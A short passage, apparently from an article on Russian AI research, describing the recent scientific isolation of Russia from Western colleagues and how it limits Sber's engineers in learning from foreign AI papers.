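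This isolation is recent. Russian and American scientists worked together on nuclear security for more than a decade, longer than Chinese and American scientists did, and Russia and the United States still share the International Space Station. Sber's engineers can learn a lot from foreign AI papers, but they have few chances to ask the people who wrote them what went wrong in the research.
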